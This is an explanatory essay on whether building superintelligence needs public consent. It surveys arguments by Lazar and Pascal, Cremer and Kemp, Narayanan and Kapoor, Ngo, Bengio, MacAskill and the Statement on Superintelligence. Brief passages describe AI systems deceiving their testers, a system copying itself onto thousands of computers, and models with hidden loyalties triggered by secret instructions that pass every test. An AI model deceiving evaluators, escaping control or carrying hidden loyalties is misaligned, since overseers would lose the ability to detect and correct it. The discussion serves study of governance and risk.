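If Congress and the American public both approved building a superintelligence, the roughly 96 per cent of the world's population outside the United States would share the danger without having had a vote.

A treaty would include more people, but many governments that could sign it never won a free election, so their signatures would be weak evidence of what their people want. The voting rule would matter as much as it does within a country. If every state had a veto, Nauru, with about 12,000 people, could block everyone else. If votes were weighted by population, a handful of large countries could decide for the rest. A worldwide citizens' assembly chosen by lot would avoid both problems. Of 1,000 members, about 40 would be American and roughly 350 would come from India or China. However, the assembly could not force the American or Chinese government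 to follow its decisions.

People who put survival first may object that if a careful country waits for the world's permission and a careless one doesn't, the wait could make everyone less safe. Anyone who regards consent as a requirement has to accept this possibility. Someone who would drop consent when insisting on it would do too much harm is treating it as one good among others. Many people would probably settle for that weaker position, holding that consent is so important that only an emergency could excuse going without it, and that the developer should not be the one who declares the emergency.

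Future people cannot consent, and the choice itself affects whether they will exist. A government could appoint someone to speak for them, but the appointee would need instructions, and those depend on a philosophical dispute. Bostrom would tell the spokesperson to prevent extinction above all, because it would deprive so many people of their lives. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp 2021) uses the work of the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns against Bostrom's approach. She thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Her spokesperson might worry about lock-in more than extinction, because on her view people who never exist have no complaint, while people born into a permanent tyranny would have a very serious one.

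### Whether to build it at all

In May 2023 many AI scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, on the website of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might do would become likely much sooner through a "rogue human" using AI. They also distrusted the executives who signed, because people who control a technology have often used it to gain wealth and power. They thought these executives were well placed to do the same, especially since the regulations they proposed would strengthen their position.

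Lazar and colleagues then gave the signatories a choice. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to national governments. If they thought the danger depended on some unpredictable scientific advance, they should put the harms already under way first. This leaves out a reasonable middle position, since a danger ten years away may need ten years of preparation. Lazar and colleagues also relied on their impression that most signatories thought runaway AI was still a long way off, which is less persuasive when leading companies expect it within a few years.

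Another part of the reply has held up better. Lazar and colleagues observed that the future of AI is under collective human control, perhaps more so than pandemics, nuclear war or climate change. They concluded that it was not enough to ask the public what rules a godlike AI should follow, and that someone also had to ask whether a democratic majority anywhere supported creating one.

The philosopher Seth Lazar returned to that question with Alex Pascal, a former domestic policy adviser to President Biden, in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). Harvard's Ash Center republished the essay, lightly revised, as *AGI and Democracy*. Lazar and Pascal define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. Such a system need not be superintelligent, but it would almost certainly be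 transformative.

Lazar and Pascal call for a "democratic greenlight, not just guardrails". Most debate about AI policy had been about guardrails, the rules that limit harm while development goes ahead. They think the public must first decide whether it wants AGI at all. A few people at a handful of companies are making that choice, and no board of directors, however well-meaning, can represent everyone whose life AGI would change.

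Lazar and Pascal also deny that public input amounts to public control. A company that asks for input has already set the agenda and chosen the questions. It might, for instance, invite 1,000 citizens to decide how a chatbot should discuss abortion. Whatever they answer, the company will still build the chatbot, and then a more powerful one. Several companies have run roughly similar exercises. Lazar and Pascal expect the public interest to conflict repeatedly with investors' interests, for example over which data a company uses to train its systems. They think that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, those investors' interests will determine its agenda, whatever its legal structure. If voters did approve AGI, Lazar and Pascal would want deep public oversight and a well-funded public developer working alongside the private ones.

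One objection to requiring public consent is that nobody held a vote on electricity or the internet. Democracies usually leave people free to invent things, and legislatures can step in when they see fit. Elected governments have heard the warnings about extinction for years and have let the companies continue, which could count as consent through representatives. Lazar and Pascal would call this a choice made by default. Their complaint is persuasive to the extent that legislators never properly considered the question or couldn't keep up with the companies. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, adds that promoters make AGI sound inevitable and regulation obsolete, and cast private companies as the rightful stewards of humanity's future. If people have heard that they have no choice, their silence is poor evidence that they agree.

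Lazar and Pascal cite human cloning as evidence that societies can stop a technology if they want to. The example is encouraging but not a close parallel to AI, since cloning a person would have no military use and little commercial value.

They also believe that AGI could end democracy even if it did exactly what people asked, because people would gradually hand over decisions for convenience. A system better than most people at every cognitive task would probably be better at governing too, so clubs, schools, workplaces and government agencies would have good reason to let it run them. After relying on it to carry out tasks, people would be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and eventually set society's priorities. Human supervisors would not prevent this, because decades of experience with automation suggest that people stop using the controls they have.

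A single vote at the beginning would not be enough to secure public consent. The public could approve AGI and then gradually hand over its authority, with majority support at every step, until later generations had none left. The public would therefore also need to keep the power to change its mind, which is why Lazar and Pascal insist that democratic institutions run by people must exercise real control over AGI.

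### Whose values define the danger

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked at research centres on existential risk in Oxford and Cambridge when they wrote *Democratising Risk*. They apply the demand for consent to the people who study catastrophe and advise governments on preventing it. They object to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which they consider by far the most influential in the field and trace largely to Bostrom. They find three beliefs in it.

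- Transhumanism is the view that it would be valuable for humans to become, or give way to, enhanced beings with longer and richer lives.
- Total utilitarianism tells people to maximise the total amount of wellbeing, including by bringing more happy people into existence.
- Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, people should choose whatever will have the best effects on the very distant future.

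Together, these beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the greatest feasible control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that, under this definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. They suspect most people would find this bizarre.

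Cremer and Kemp have some evidence that the underlying beliefs are unusual. In one survey, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of moral theories that includes utilitarianism. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90 per cent of the 760 who responded were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. Neither survey measured what the world's population thinks about the distant future, and Cremer and Kemp say much more research is needed. They accept that an unpopular view may be true, but they argue that nobody knows which moral theory is correct, so it is dangerous for a small group with unusual values, rich donors and access to governments to decide which risks everyone should run.

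Cremer and Kemp are not satisfied with Ord's plan to reach safety first and reflect afterwards. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but they argue that humanity cannot tell what threatens its potential until it has some idea of what that potential is. Almost everyone can agree to avoid extinction, but a future that one person considers a catastrophe may be a good life to another. Ord writes that if "we" steer humanity to safety there will be time to think, and Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" are. They also note that he ranks AI as the greatest risk, yet recommends research on making advanced AI safe instead of recommending that it be delayed, stopped or put under democratic control.

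Cremer and Kemp's other main worry is that measures against catastrophe can themselves do great harm. Governments have often used a threat to justify emergency powers, then kept them. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions still underpin much of American surveillance. The threat of nuclear war led the country to give the president sole power to launch a nuclear attack, and to adopt enormous military secrecy. Cremer and Kemp call this habit the "Stomp Reflex". Governments could use extinction, the largest threat imaginable, to justify the largest powers. They think Bostrom's ideas about worldwide surveillance could help an aspiring autocrat, whatever Bostrom intended. The people running such a system might also be the ones creating the danger, since armed forces, powerful states and huge technology firms both conduct surveillance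 and create catastrophic risks.

They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for how severe each disaster was. This suggests that emergency powers fail to protect people, but governments may also use more of them when a disaster is already going badly. The historical examples are stronger evidence that emergency powers can outlast an emergency than that they fail to protect people during one.

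Cremer and Kemp propose several remedies. Researchers should study how likely extinction is separately from how bad it would be and from which futures are worth wanting, and they should state their moral assumptions openly. They should borrow methods from climate science and disaster research, which examine the hazard, people's vulnerability and exposure to it, and the side effects of any response. They should also seriously consider bans and moratoria, since a 1976 treaty seems to have curbed research into the military use of weather modification. The field should recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. Most importantly, its policy recommendations should go through deliberative assemblies and require approval from ordinary citizens, who will bear the risk. Cremer and Kemp also expect such groups to make better decisions than a few experts would, but their argument from consent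 does not depend on this.

### Replies from effective altruists

Effective altruists disputed much of this in online discussions of the paper. One critic pointed out that the scientists on the United Nations' climate panel are mostly highly educated Western men who care more about the environment than the average voter does, and asked whether Cremer and Kemp wanted to replace them with a citizens' assembly. He also asked whether anyone who wanted to do good democratically should simply donate to their own government. Majorities, he noted, have been terribly wrong. A few centuries ago, most people held appalling views about women, animals and people of other races, and reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill were right to oppose those views. Independent central banks also seem to set interest rates better than elected politicians do.

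The paper's defenders replied that nobody had proposed getting rid of experts. Citizens' assemblies on climate change hear from scientists before they deliberate. Cremer and Kemp treat democracy as a matter of degree, so there are many options between leaving decisions to a handful of donors and holding a referendum. One defender added that Bentham argued for reducing the privileges of people like himself, whereas wealthy supporters of existential risk research may be reinforcing theirs.

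The argument from consent concerns imposing risks on others. Critics reply that people may hold and publish unpopular views, and donate to unpopular causes, without asking a majority. They are surely right, but this does not answer the argument. Mill tried to persuade Parliament to give women the vote, and Parliament was free to refuse. Central banks set interest rates because legislatures gave them the job, and legislatures can usually take it back.

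It is harder to answer the critics who expected a global citizens' assembly with a free hand to spend far less on preventing engineered pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI. They offered little evidence, but if they are right, giving the public control over protective work could make everyone less safe. Also, if safety measures must wait for public approval but companies may build AI without it, the requirement restrains only the people trying to reduce the danger. Cremer and Kemp's proposal would be fairer and safer if companies had to wait for approval as well.

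### If extinction is unlikely

The argument from imposed risk assumes that extinction from AI is a serious danger, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. They call AI a "normal technology", but they still consider it important. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), a Persuasion interview, Narayanan compared its likely effects to those of electricity and the industrial revolutions, and expected them to take decades. He also called existential threats a valid thing to worry about.

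Narayanan and Kapoor describe catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. In the classic story of misalignment, an AI told to make paperclips seizes the world's resources to make more of them. They find this implausible because organisations test new technology on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips when sent to the shop would never get control of a factory. They regard AI systems that deceive their testers as an important engineering problem that other AI systems can help to solve.

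If they are right, policies meant to prevent extinction may do more harm than good. Preventing a superintelligence from escaping human control seems to require "nonproliferation", or limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or a ban on releasing model weights. These limits concentrate power in fewer companies and make society dependent on a few systems. A single flaw could then affect everyone, much as worms in the 2000s spread through the many computers running Microsoft Windows. Because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling, governments would need ever harsher measures to enforce the limits.

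Narayanan and Kapoor prefer "resilience", the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could strengthen the free press, protect whistleblowers, require developers to report dangerous incidents, and help hospitals and power companies defend their computers. Most of these measures would be useful even if AI proved far more dangerous than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. They also favour competition and the open release of models, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they advise governments to pursue those policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

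Their case against nonproliferation depends on extinction being unlikely enough, but they give no probability and reject such estimates as personal judgments without a sound basis. They also cannot quantify the harm from concentrated power. Calling a risk speculative doesn't remove the need for consent. A doctor has to get a person's consent before testing a new drug on them because nobody knows yet whether it is harmless.

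### How the argument stood in 2026

The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI would change the job market slowly, but he found its dangers abnormal. According to their summary of his *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he pointed to the risk of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to AI systems gaining abilities their developers did not expect. He thought these dangers justified "extraordinary" rules to stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), published under the name oliviahelens, suggested that the original essay remained popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

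Kapoor and Narayanan answered Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argued that a government action is more extraordinary, and needs stronger justification, the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They noted that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later made online banking possible. They also thought restrictions could gain little time, because freely available models trail the best private ones by only months. But they conceded that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and that schools, hospitals and power grids were at real risk.

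They also conceded that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore less reassuring. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts claiming to solve 377 open questions in mathematics with the columnist's bank, which still had no chatbot that could sort out a funds transfer. The bank's caution protects its customers from a bad chatbot, but it does nothing about a dangerous system still inside its developer's laboratory, where it could do damage before any customer could test it on minor tasks.

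Narayanan has since put a clearer limit on his view. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. In September Anthropic published a chart showing how much of its AI research its own systems were doing, and Narayanan denied that it showed an intelligence explosion was near. He noted that companies had already handed most of their programming to AI without making software engineers obsolete. He expects people to keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control.

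But he also wrote that control could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop without those human checks. He thinks regulating this is more important and more practical than regulating how much computing power a developer uses. This brings him closer to the people he has been arguing with, since he now names a kind of AI development that governments might have to restrict before it does any harm. A rule against closing the loop would limit how companies build AI but not who may build it, so it need not concentrate power as licences would, though somebody would still have to inspect the laboratories.

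## The case that public participation makes survival more likely

Many people think public involvement usually makes decisions safer, so even someone who cared only about survival should want people to have a say. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote *Democratising Risk*, later wrote *Goliath's Curse*, a book about societal collapse. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* (2026) reports a talk in which he argued that ordinary people should have more say over the technologies shaping their future.

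Public participation might reduce the risk of extinction by restraining developers, making safety rules last, exposing mistakes or making it harder to seize power in secret. It may do so only in some forms.

### How participation could reduce the risk

A company that launches a dangerous system keeps much of the profit but bears only a tiny part of the harm. In an invented example, a launch would earn its owners $100 billion and carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The owners risk their own lives too, but nearly all of the 80 million expected deaths would be among people who get little or none of the money. Those people have a strong reason to demand a safer system, and they can press for one through elections, lawsuits and boycotts. *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) points out that an AI system that cannot act on its own is safer but has far fewer commercial uses, so a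 company that wants to dominate the market has a reason to build the riskier kind.

Some developers seem to worry about public anger. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, remembers hearing at the company that it needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let it build the technology. His comment appears in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a post by the blogger thezvi. If that view was common, public pressure can restrain a company. But a company may respond to the pressure by improving its advertising instead of making its systems safer.

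Public backing could make safety rules last longer. A pause might have to continue for decades, through many changes of government, and officials can easily drop a rule their predecessors adopted without much public support. Enforcement also depends on ordinary people, since an engineer who considers a ban fair is more likely to report a colleague who secretly breaks it. The Collective Intelligence Project cites the protests against China's zero-Covid policy, and the government's sudden reversal, as an example of the risks of illegitimacy. The example is weaker than it looks, because the policy had lasted almost three years and a more contagious variant had made it much harder to sustain. Public support also doesn't guarantee obedience. Large majorities in Congress and nearly every American state legislature approved the ban on alcohol that began in 1920, but millions of people kept drinking,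 and the country repealed it in 1933.

Outsiders may also notice mistakes that a small, like-minded group misses. Cremer and Kemp call the study of existential risk "elitist", a term they use in the political theorist Hélène Landemore's sense. They mean that people in the field have some power over decisions, but that a random selection of people would be unlikely to produce such a group. Because people in the field have such similar backgrounds, they may all overlook the same problem.

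Dependence on a few donors can make this worse. By late 2021 Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, so a critic of the field's leading ideas could easily offend one of its main funders. By Cremer's account, Cremer and Kemp lost friends, collaborators and mentors in disputes over whether to publish their paper and whether it would cost them and their institutions funding. This is only one side's account, and the paper was published. Still, researchers who fear losing their salaries will probably point out fewer mistakes.

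Wider scrutiny helps only if the people who join bring different knowledge or perspectives. A thousand citizens who all hear from the same two experts may adopt those experts' errors. Ordinary people can also more easily tell when a plan ignores something they value than find a flaw in a test for deceptive AI, which is a job for independent scientists.

Finally, openness could make it harder to seize power in secret. Past coups needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse an order or warn somebody. A person who controlled a sufficiently capable AI system would need far fewer helpers. If companies had to disclose what their strongest systems can do and who gives them instructions, outsiders would have a better chance of reacting in time. Disclosure would mainly protect against lock-in, though it could also help prevent extinction if a struggle for control might end in war or a reckless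 launch. But news that one company is far ahead may also make its rivals hurry.

### Ngo on power and resistance

People who fear extinction can provoke opposition by trying to control too much. In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo (2024) describes the AI safety community (the researchers, campaigners and donors who work to prevent AI disasters) as "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power, whatever its motives. It raises a lot of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, favours people who share its worries when giving out jobs and grants, recruits students, and tries to keep some research and model weights private.

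Ngo thinks every group has to seek some power to achieve anything, but he thinks the AI safety community does so more than most advocacy groups. Its members tend to judge actions by their results, and power helps achieve almost any result. Many believe the rest of the world will act too late, so they feel they need a central plan of their own. They also focus more on elites, partly because the movement is young and the danger is abstract.

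People resist anyone who seems to be gathering power. They can't easily check someone's motives, and selfish people also offer good arguments, so it makes sense to judge a policy partly by who would gain power from it. Ngo's examples include criticism of companies for withholding their models and of billionaires for dominating the funding, news stories that treat AI safety as a kind of conspiracy, and a movement to speed up AI that formed around open-source models. Suppose a safety group persuades a government to license large AI projects, then supplies most of the experts who grant the licences. Even if the group sincerely believes it is protecting everyone, a start-up that fails to get a licence will see a clique deciding who may compete, and will look for politicians willing to abolish the system.

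Ngo expects these struggles to get harder as more people realise how much power AI could bring, because people who are extremely good at winning them will join in. He therefore recommends paying more attention to legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing checks that stop power from becoming too concentrated. He also thinks decision-makers' broad competence matters more than whether they already worry about AI. He expects most of them to start worrying as the danger becomes more obvious, and they will then need to respond sensibly to confusing and stressful events.

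In a later addition, Ngo warned people against believing it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who believes this will try to control anybody who might spoil the plan. The attempt will probably backfire, leaving them more worried and more eager for control. Putting governments in charge may not solve the problem. In the discussion of his talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), Ngo said that political insiders find it hard to oppose the growth of state power.

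Ngo worked at OpenAI when he wrote the 2024 post. Several commenters objected that the company was trying to gain far more power than any safety group, and that much of the behaviour he described was people trying to stop it. The post does call AI companies strongly power-seeking, but Ngo focused on the safety community because he thought most people already knew this about companies. That is a fair reason, though it doesn't address how anyone could restrain such companies without gaining some power over them.

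Other commenters doubted the comparison with other movements, and asked whether the AI safety community sought more power than, say, the Sierra Club or the Fabian Society. One pointed out that environmentalists were bound to meet resistance because they wanted polluters to pay for the damage. Effective limits on AI companies would also cost those companies money, even if they were proposed politely. Another said that asking the American government to act gives a person hardly any power. Ngo replied that most proposals for regulation would, in effect, let AI safety people decide which models to allow.

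Some of the movement's history supports him. He notes that safety advocates helped found three of the leading AI companies, and Landau-Taylor (2025) claims in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* that the movement has only accelerated the technology it fears. Ngo has since suggested that activist groups often bring about the opposite of what they want. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure* answers that ordinary mistakes explain most such cases. If so, a group could harm its own cause without seeking power, and being more cooperative would not be enough to prevent that.

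A more serious problem is that public involvement could divide Americans over AI safety along party lines. A later reviewer of Ngo's post thinks he and his readers greatly underestimated how hard this would be to prevent once the issue became prominent. Legislators rarely pass strict laws on subjects voters ignore, but if one party adopts AI safety, the other may oppose it for that reason alone. The reviewer sees no good way to avoid this without electoral reform.

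### Bengio's case for checks and balances

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, values democracy for its own sake and also expects it to make safer decisions about AI. He concedes that a dictator can act faster, but argues that a dictator with nobody to check him may act far too confidently on a mistaken belief, and will probably care more about keeping power than about the danger to everyone else.

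Bengio illustrates the point with a comparison from machine learning. Maximum likelihood, one way to train a system, leaves it with a single explanation of the data, while a Bayesian system weighs every plausible explanation by its probability. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that a new model is harmless and a 30 per cent chance that it is deceiving its testers. A dictator who considers only the likelier explanation will launch it, but a Bayesian will wait because a disaster would be far worse than a delay.

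Democracies don't automatically decide in the Bayesian way. If 70 per cent of voters believe the model is harmless and 30 per cent believe it is deceptive, a simple majority vote will launch it too. The minority's fear affects the outcome only if the majority takes it seriously in debate, or if a court, a second chamber or a regulator can hold up the launch. Bengio's comparison therefore supports checks and balances, which he also emphasises, better than it supports voting. He does not compare how democracies and dictatorships have handled dangerous technologies. The record is mixed, since the United States, a democracy, built the first nuclear weapons and is the only country to have used them in war.

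Bengio wants several democracies to fund a network of non-profit laboratories to develop AI systems that would defend humanity against "rogue" ones. The laboratories would be independent of governments, and their rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. He thinks companies are unsuitable because investors would push them to expand and to keep discoveries from competitors. If one country stopped being a democracy, or one laboratory lost control of a system, the other laboratories could respond with comparable systems. (More laboratories would also mean more places where an accident could start.) An umbrella organisation linked to the United Nations would help stop a few rich countries from keeping all the power.

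He also insists that many of the results stay secret, because terrorists or a rogue AI could study published defences and find ways around them. Ordinary people would have to trust insiders about whether the laboratories were safe. The plan could restrain reckless companies and make it harder for one government to seize control, but the public would have little direct say, and outside critics would not be able to examine much of the work.

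### Better ways to decide together

The Collective Intelligence Project blames many failures to control technology on outdated ways of making decisions. An election lets a citizen choose a party every few years, which reveals almost nothing about how fast she wants AI to develop or what risks she would accept. The project hopes that better methods can combine progress, participation and safety. It admires Pol.is, a program in which people vote on one another's short statements. In Taiwan, civic technologists used it to find statements with broad support, which became a foundation for complex legislation. A similar exercise on AI might show that people who want fast development and people who want a pause both support compulsory safety tests. A government could then require the tests while the argument about speed continued.

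The project also wants to change how developers raise money, and has been designing a "CI Corporation" that would cap what investors can earn. Investors who had reached the cap would gain nothing from a riskier product. OpenAI set such a cap in 2019 but dropped it when it restructured in 2025, so a cap does little good unless someone outside the company can enforce it.

According to the project itself, many promising methods lack the data to show how well they work in different settings, and people may still have to make some trade-offs. The project aims to give them good information about the results and about what others prefer when they do. This is more modest than a promise to achieve all three goals at once, and more believable. A program that finds common ground is most useful where some exists, and would help much less if half a country wanted superintelligence immediately and the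 other half never wanted it.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on superintelligence at least until both most scientists consider it safe and controllable and the project has "strong public buy-in". More than 71,000 people have signed. According to Hardin, they included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. This is some evidence that AI safety need not divide people by party, although signing a statement is much easier than agreeing on a law.

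Under the statement's wording, both conditions must be met before the ban can end, but meeting them does not guarantee that it will. People who never want superintelligence can therefore sign too, and a comment on *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* acknowledges that signing allies a person with them. The signatories disagree about whether they have called for a ban. One of them wrote in Asia Times that the statement was an unequivocal call for a global ban. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

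At present neither condition for lifting the ban holds, so nobody has to choose between them. But if scientists learned to control superintelligence to almost everyone's satisfaction and most of the public still said no, people who signed to prevent extinction would have lost their main reason for the ban. Russell's description gives the public no obvious veto. *Signing the Statement on Superintelligence*, by a couple who fund AI safety research, gives the need to "buy time" for such work as their reason for signing, and by then the work would have succeeded. The opening of Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), published on the day of the launch, mentioned the scientific condition but not the public one.

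Other signatories would have reasons to keep the ban. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, complained that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether doing so was acceptable, and a safer design would not resolve that complaint. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and the actor Stephen Fry consider superintelligence unnecessary because people can get great benefits from AI tools they control. But if those tools failed to cure a disease that superintelligence could cure, Harari and Fry would have to explain to the patients why the public's refusal should stand.

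Now suppose the public is eager for superintelligence, perhaps because a less advanced system has just cured Alzheimer's disease, while many scientists think the next one might kill everyone. Those who signed to prevent extinction would keep the ban despite the majority. Those who signed to give the public a say might reply that the public may risk its own life, as a patient may choose dangerous surgery. But the risk would also fall on people who voted no and on other countries, so most of them would have reason to keep the ban too. A few might give up the scientific condition. One signatory, for example, might accept some risk if superintelligence were to benefit all of humanity, but expects the United States or China to keep most of the gains. The coalition would therefore probably stay united if the public were eager, but split if the public were reluctant.

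The term "buy-in" also leaves unclear which country's public must agree and how large a majority is enough, and a company might hope to win it with advertising. A reader of thezvi asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met both conditions. Many won wide support after people had lived with them, but a superintelligence that might kill everyone allows no such trial period.

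The policy analyst Dean Ball objected that enforcing a ban would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power. If he is right, a statement calling for public consent could lead to a body the public does not control. Supporters of a ban replied that societies already ban unsafe technologies without such a body. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, added that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour were far easier to put into practice. International nuclear inspections may offer a middle course, since inspectors visit sites in many countries without an army, although they failed to stop North Korea from building a bomb.

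### Where the argument fails

Public pressure makes AI safer only while the public wants caution. Voters who are ill, poor or afraid of a rival country might come to want superintelligence quickly. Politicians would then compete to remove safeguards, and public pressure would push developers to move faster. Giving the public only a veto would reduce this danger, but impatient voters could still vote out the officials who enforce the safeguards.

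Some protective measures have to be secret, like much of Bengio's defensive research. Inspectors who suspect a foreign government of hiding an AI project may also need to investigate without announcing it. Democracies often handle such cases by letting a few elected representatives see secret material, as when legislators oversee intelligence agencies. The representatives can look for abuses, but they may grow too close to the agency they oversee, and the public has to take their word for what they found.

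The public has no time to deliberate when a decision is needed within days, and rules approved in advance may not cover the emergency. Suppose a company finds that its most capable system has copied itself onto thousands of computers around the world, and governments must decide whether to shut down large parts of the internet. People might obey an order to switch off their machines more readily if they trusted whoever gave it. Beyond that, participation would help only as far as voters had already chosen competent leaders.

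## What survival is worth when a few decide the outcome

Giving the public a say can make survival less likely, for instance when impatient voters want a dangerous system quickly. Anyone facing that conflict has to decide how much extra risk of extinction to accept to keep the public involved. The answer depends on how good life would be if humanity survived but a few people decided everything. A small gain in safety could justify leaving the public out if life would be almost as good as under a democracy, but even a large gain might not if life would be dreadful.

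### Surviving and flourishing

Researchers at Forethought, which studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI, argue that avoiding extinction is not enough. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates the value of the future by multiplying two numbers. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity avoids extinction, permanent disempowerment by AI, or anything else that would soon make the future nearly worthless. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be if humanity survives, as a share of the best future it could achieve.

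In an example close to his own view, MacAskill sets Surviving at 80 per cent and Flourishing at 10 per cent. Multiplying them gives a future worth 8 per cent of the best possible one. Removing every threat to survival would raise this to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, with the same odds of survival, would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

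This compares solving one problem completely with solving the other completely, but nobody can do either. A donor needs to know what the next million dollars would achieve. MacAskill admits that it is unclear how anyone can improve Flourishing, and he considers this the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the two aims are roughly equal in priority.

The low figure for Flourishing also reflects a very demanding standard. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that today's world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, yet would be far better than the world we have now. Someone who would happily settle for that has little reason to risk everybody's life for more.

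Forethought's researchers link Flourishing to how many people hold power. Moral progress often comes from open debate, and a dictator can avoid hearing opposing views. When power is shared, people with different values can also bargain. If some care most about protecting nature on Earth and others about settling space, both can get most of what they want, but a ruler who cares about neither may give them nothing. Majority rule does not guarantee a good future either. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that a tyranny of the majority could ban some of the best things in life.

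MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse also challenge the idea that humanity can survive first and choose its future afterwards. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they expect AI to do so much research that a century of technological progress takes less than a decade. If the last century had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They argue that people will face some choices before anyone has a trustworthy superintelligence to help, and that other measures, such as agreements to share power, will work only if people start on them early. The need to start early is plausible, since companies and countries have more reason to promise to share power while none of them knows who will win.

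### The 2025 debate

Effective altruists argued about these priorities during the EA Forum's Existential Choices Debate Week in 2025. Voters marked on a scale how far they agreed that one more talented person or donor would do more good by reducing the chance of extinction than by improving the futures in which "we" survive. In the *Discussion Thread*, positions ranged from one step short of complete disagreement to fairly strong agreement.

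Supporters of work to prevent extinction mostly doubted that anyone could improve the distant future on purpose. One thought extinction might be the only event whose effects would reliably last. Another noted that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, whereas most moral theories recommend preventing extinction. The chance that our ideals will look bad later is a good reason not to impose one generation's idea of utopia, but it also counts against letting a few rulers impose theirs.

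On the other side, several people feared a future full of suffering, for example if society treated sentient AI systems as it now treats farm animals. They saw little good in making such a future more likely. One participant thought AI might be easy to make obedient but hard to govern, so a government or company could use it to trap humanity in a dystopia. Others said few people were working out how to reach a worthwhile future after AI matched human abilities. A sceptic replied that nearly every political movement tries to steer humanity in a better direction.

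Even a lopsided vote would have been hard to interpret, because the participants did not agree on what "extinction" meant. The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, which could include AI, so "we" might survive even if an AI killed every human and built its own civilisation. One voter ignored the definition for that reason. Another accepted it and concluded that most work on AI risk is about improving the future rather than preventing extinction. These two voters could have wanted to fund the same research and still voted on opposite sides.

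### How a small group could seize power

If AI did the work of soldiers and officials, a ruler would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. MacAskill's *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025) summarises three dangers that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identified in their study of coups carried out with AI.

- Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to the law. A president with such an army could order it to close the parliament without worrying that the troops would disobey.
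- Systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. An engineer might build a model that passes every test but obeys him when he gives a hidden instruction.
- A small group could have exclusive access to systems that are extremely good at strategy, hacking or designing weapons, and use them before anyone else has a defence.

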